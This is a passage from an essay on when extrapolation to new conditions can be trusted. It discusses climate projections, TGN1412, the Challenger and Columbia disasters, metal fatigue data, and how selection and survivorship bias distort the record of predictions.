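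Long extrapolations can succeed when the mechanisms are known. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after adjusting for errors in the modellers' guesses about future emissions and other influences on the climate. During that warming, carbon dioxide rose to levels no human had ever experienced. This is some of the better evidence that prior knowledge can replace entering a regime, because the projections were published beforehand and the study did not select them for their accuracy. But they were projections of a smooth global average, and the same models could be right about that and wrong about where an ice sheet or an ocean current tips.

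TGN1412 shows better than Bravo what happens when the list of mechanisms is incomplete. The trial's planners knew the drug could overstimulate T cells, but the animals they relied on could not show it. A cautious bound, like the one in the atmospheric ignition calculation, can cover an error in estimating a known mechanism but not a mechanism nobody has thought of.

Damaged seals were a warning before the Challenger accident, but people misread them, perhaps because a damaged part that holds can look like proof of a safety margin. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes how, after Challenger, the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some of the astronauts worried about the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat during re-entry. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after foam from its fuel tank had struck the heat shield on a wing. Foam had come off on many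 earlier flights, and those shuttles had returned safely. The engineers at SPERT I, by contrast, saw no sign of the pressure pulse beforehand. A warning sign is useful evidence of danger, but its absence is reassuring only if there is some reason to expect that danger would produce one.

### Which predictions people remember

Cases like these are a poor guide to how often extrapolation fails, because most of them became famous by failing. Suppose people make 1,000 predictions about new conditions and ten go disastrously wrong. If books describe all ten disasters but only one in a hundred of the successes, a reader will find about ten of each and conclude that extrapolation fails half the time, when the true rate is 1%. Bravo and Koon came from the same programme in the same spring, but only Bravo is a standard example.

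A fair estimate needs a list of predictions compiled without looking at the results, as Emanuel and Hausfather and their colleagues did. Such studies are uncommon, and most cover a single field. Another approach is to extrapolate from artificial data, where the right answer is known in advance. *The Risks of Extrapolations of Metal Fatigue Data* (1988) did this for metal fatigue, using simulated samples of 10, 20 or 50 specimens. The task was to predict the point by which 1% of specimens would have failed. A sample of 10 has only about a 10% chance of including a specimen that weak, and a sample of 50 has a 39% chance.

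The study compared fitting a straight line on a suitable scale with applying extreme value theory to the weakest 40% of the sample. With 50 specimens, extreme value theory did better. With the smaller samples usual in the field, which have hardly any data near the tail, the straight line was "equally good (or poor)". Experiments with neural networks by Aguilar and colleagues found much larger errors with plentiful data, but used laws chosen to be hard to tell apart. The size of the errors in such a study depends on which laws its designers think of, and nobody knows how closely those resemble the laws people meet in practice.

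Warnings are even harder to score than reassurances. If NASA had waited for a warmer day and Challenger had flown safely, nobody would have found out that a launch at 31°F would have destroyed it, and the engineers who objected might have seemed overcautious. When people heed a warning, they usually don't find out whether it was right, so the record contains mostly warnings that people ignored. Of those, the ones that came true are far better known than the ones that didn't. It is therefore hard to tell how often people who predict disasters are right.

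The record of predictions about events that nobody would survive is misleading as well as incomplete, because it can only include successes. Suppose there are two methods of judging whether an experiment could destroy the world. One in ten experiments approved by the first method is fatal, compared with one in a million for the second. A civilisation that runs five experiments approved by the first method has a 59% chance of surviving. But every civilisation that survives five experiments, under either method, will have seen five correct predictions out of five, so it can't tell from its own record which method it has been using. Physicists correctly calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody could have recorded the result if they had been wrong.

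People can still test the parts of such a prediction. The calculation depended on the rate at which nitrogen nuclei react, which physicists can measure safely in an accelerator, a few nuclei at a time. A measured rate higher than the one in the report would have counted against the argument.
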